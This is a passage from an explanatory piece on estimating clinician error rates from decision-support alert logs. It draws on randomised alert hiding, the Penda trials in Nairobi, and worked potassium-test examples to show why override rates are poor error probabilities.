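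Hiding a random share of alerts shows what clinicians do without them. Suppose 1,000 patients need a potassium test and the software hides the warning for a random half. Clinicians miss the test for 300 of the 500 patients without a warning and for 180 of the 500 with one, so the error probability is 0.60 without the warning and 0.36 with it. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 0.6, the kind of multiplier a reliability analysis uses to adjust for a working condition. Reviewers only have to determine which patients needed a test and which of them got one.

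Penda's trials in Nairobi show the practical difficulties of withholding advice. In the 2025 trial, Agweyu and colleagues assigned each clinician to have the tool for all patients or for none, because a clinician who switched back and forth could have applied its lessons to patients in the comparison group. The trial enrolled more than 9,000 patients but had only 103 clinicians to randomise. A configuration error also gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool for a time.

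A hospital shouldn't hide an alert that it has good reason to think prevents serious harm, such as a reliable warning about a life-threatening allergy. Hiding a reminder that clinicians override 98% of the time would be much easier to defend, but staff would still need a rule for stopping the trial if patients in one group do worse.

Many errors hurt nobody, and some injuries follow good decisions, so later harm is an imperfect measure of error, even though an injury seems less open to argument than a reviewer's verdict. Penda found no patient harmed by the 67 harmful recommendations that clinicians adopted from the 2024 tool, but with so few cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 4%.

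Comparing rates of serious injury takes far more patients. The 2025 trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in events this rare could take more than 100,000 patients.

Outcome data are more useful for estimating what happens after an error. In the Boston intensive care units, the patient received the drug after only 20 of the 159 inappropriate high-dose overrides. Lyons and colleagues interviewed eight senior staff to map the safeguards that can stop such errors in emergency department medication. A hospital could combine such a map with its own counts to estimate how often each safeguard fails.

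### Using a log without an audit

A hospital that has not reviewed any charts should report a range for its error rate instead of a single figure. If clinicians accept 10% of alerts and alert precision is somewhere between 5% and 30%, errors could make up 0% to 40% of responses. The hospital should also state whether it counted alerts, orders or patients, and how it treated alerts that nobody answered.

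Comparing two groups in the same log is informative only if alert precision is similar in both. Otherwise, a higher override rate at night could reflect worse alerts rather than tired clinicians.

When precision is similar, the ratio of acceptance rates is more useful than the ratio of override rates. Suppose the clinicians in the potassium audit accept both right and wrong advice half as often at night. The acceptance rate also halves, from 10% to 5%. The override rate rises only from 90% to 95%, although the probability of overriding right advice nearly doubles, from 36% to 68%.

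Even this ratio assumes that acceptance of right and wrong advice fell by the same proportion, and the log doesn't show whether it did. The depression alert at UCLA is a reasonable candidate for such a comparison, because its trigger stayed the same.

A log needs a new audit when the software changes. Skogstad and colleagues warn that if an AI system keeps learning, an analysis of how people work with it will quickly go out of date. Some results may carry over between versions. Clinicians in Nairobi fully or partly followed 58% of the harmful recommendations from the 2024 tool and 60% of the unsafe warnings from the 2025 version. But the second figure comes from only 42 warnings, so its confidence interval runs from about 44% to 73%.

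Analysts should never enter an override rate into a risk calculation as an error probability. The override rate equals the probability of overriding right advice only if clinicians override right and wrong advice equally often. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a patient who needs a potassium test goes without one, and a pharmacist misses 30% of the cases that the clinician has missed. The 90% override rate gives a probability of 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3), while the audited 36% gives 0.11.
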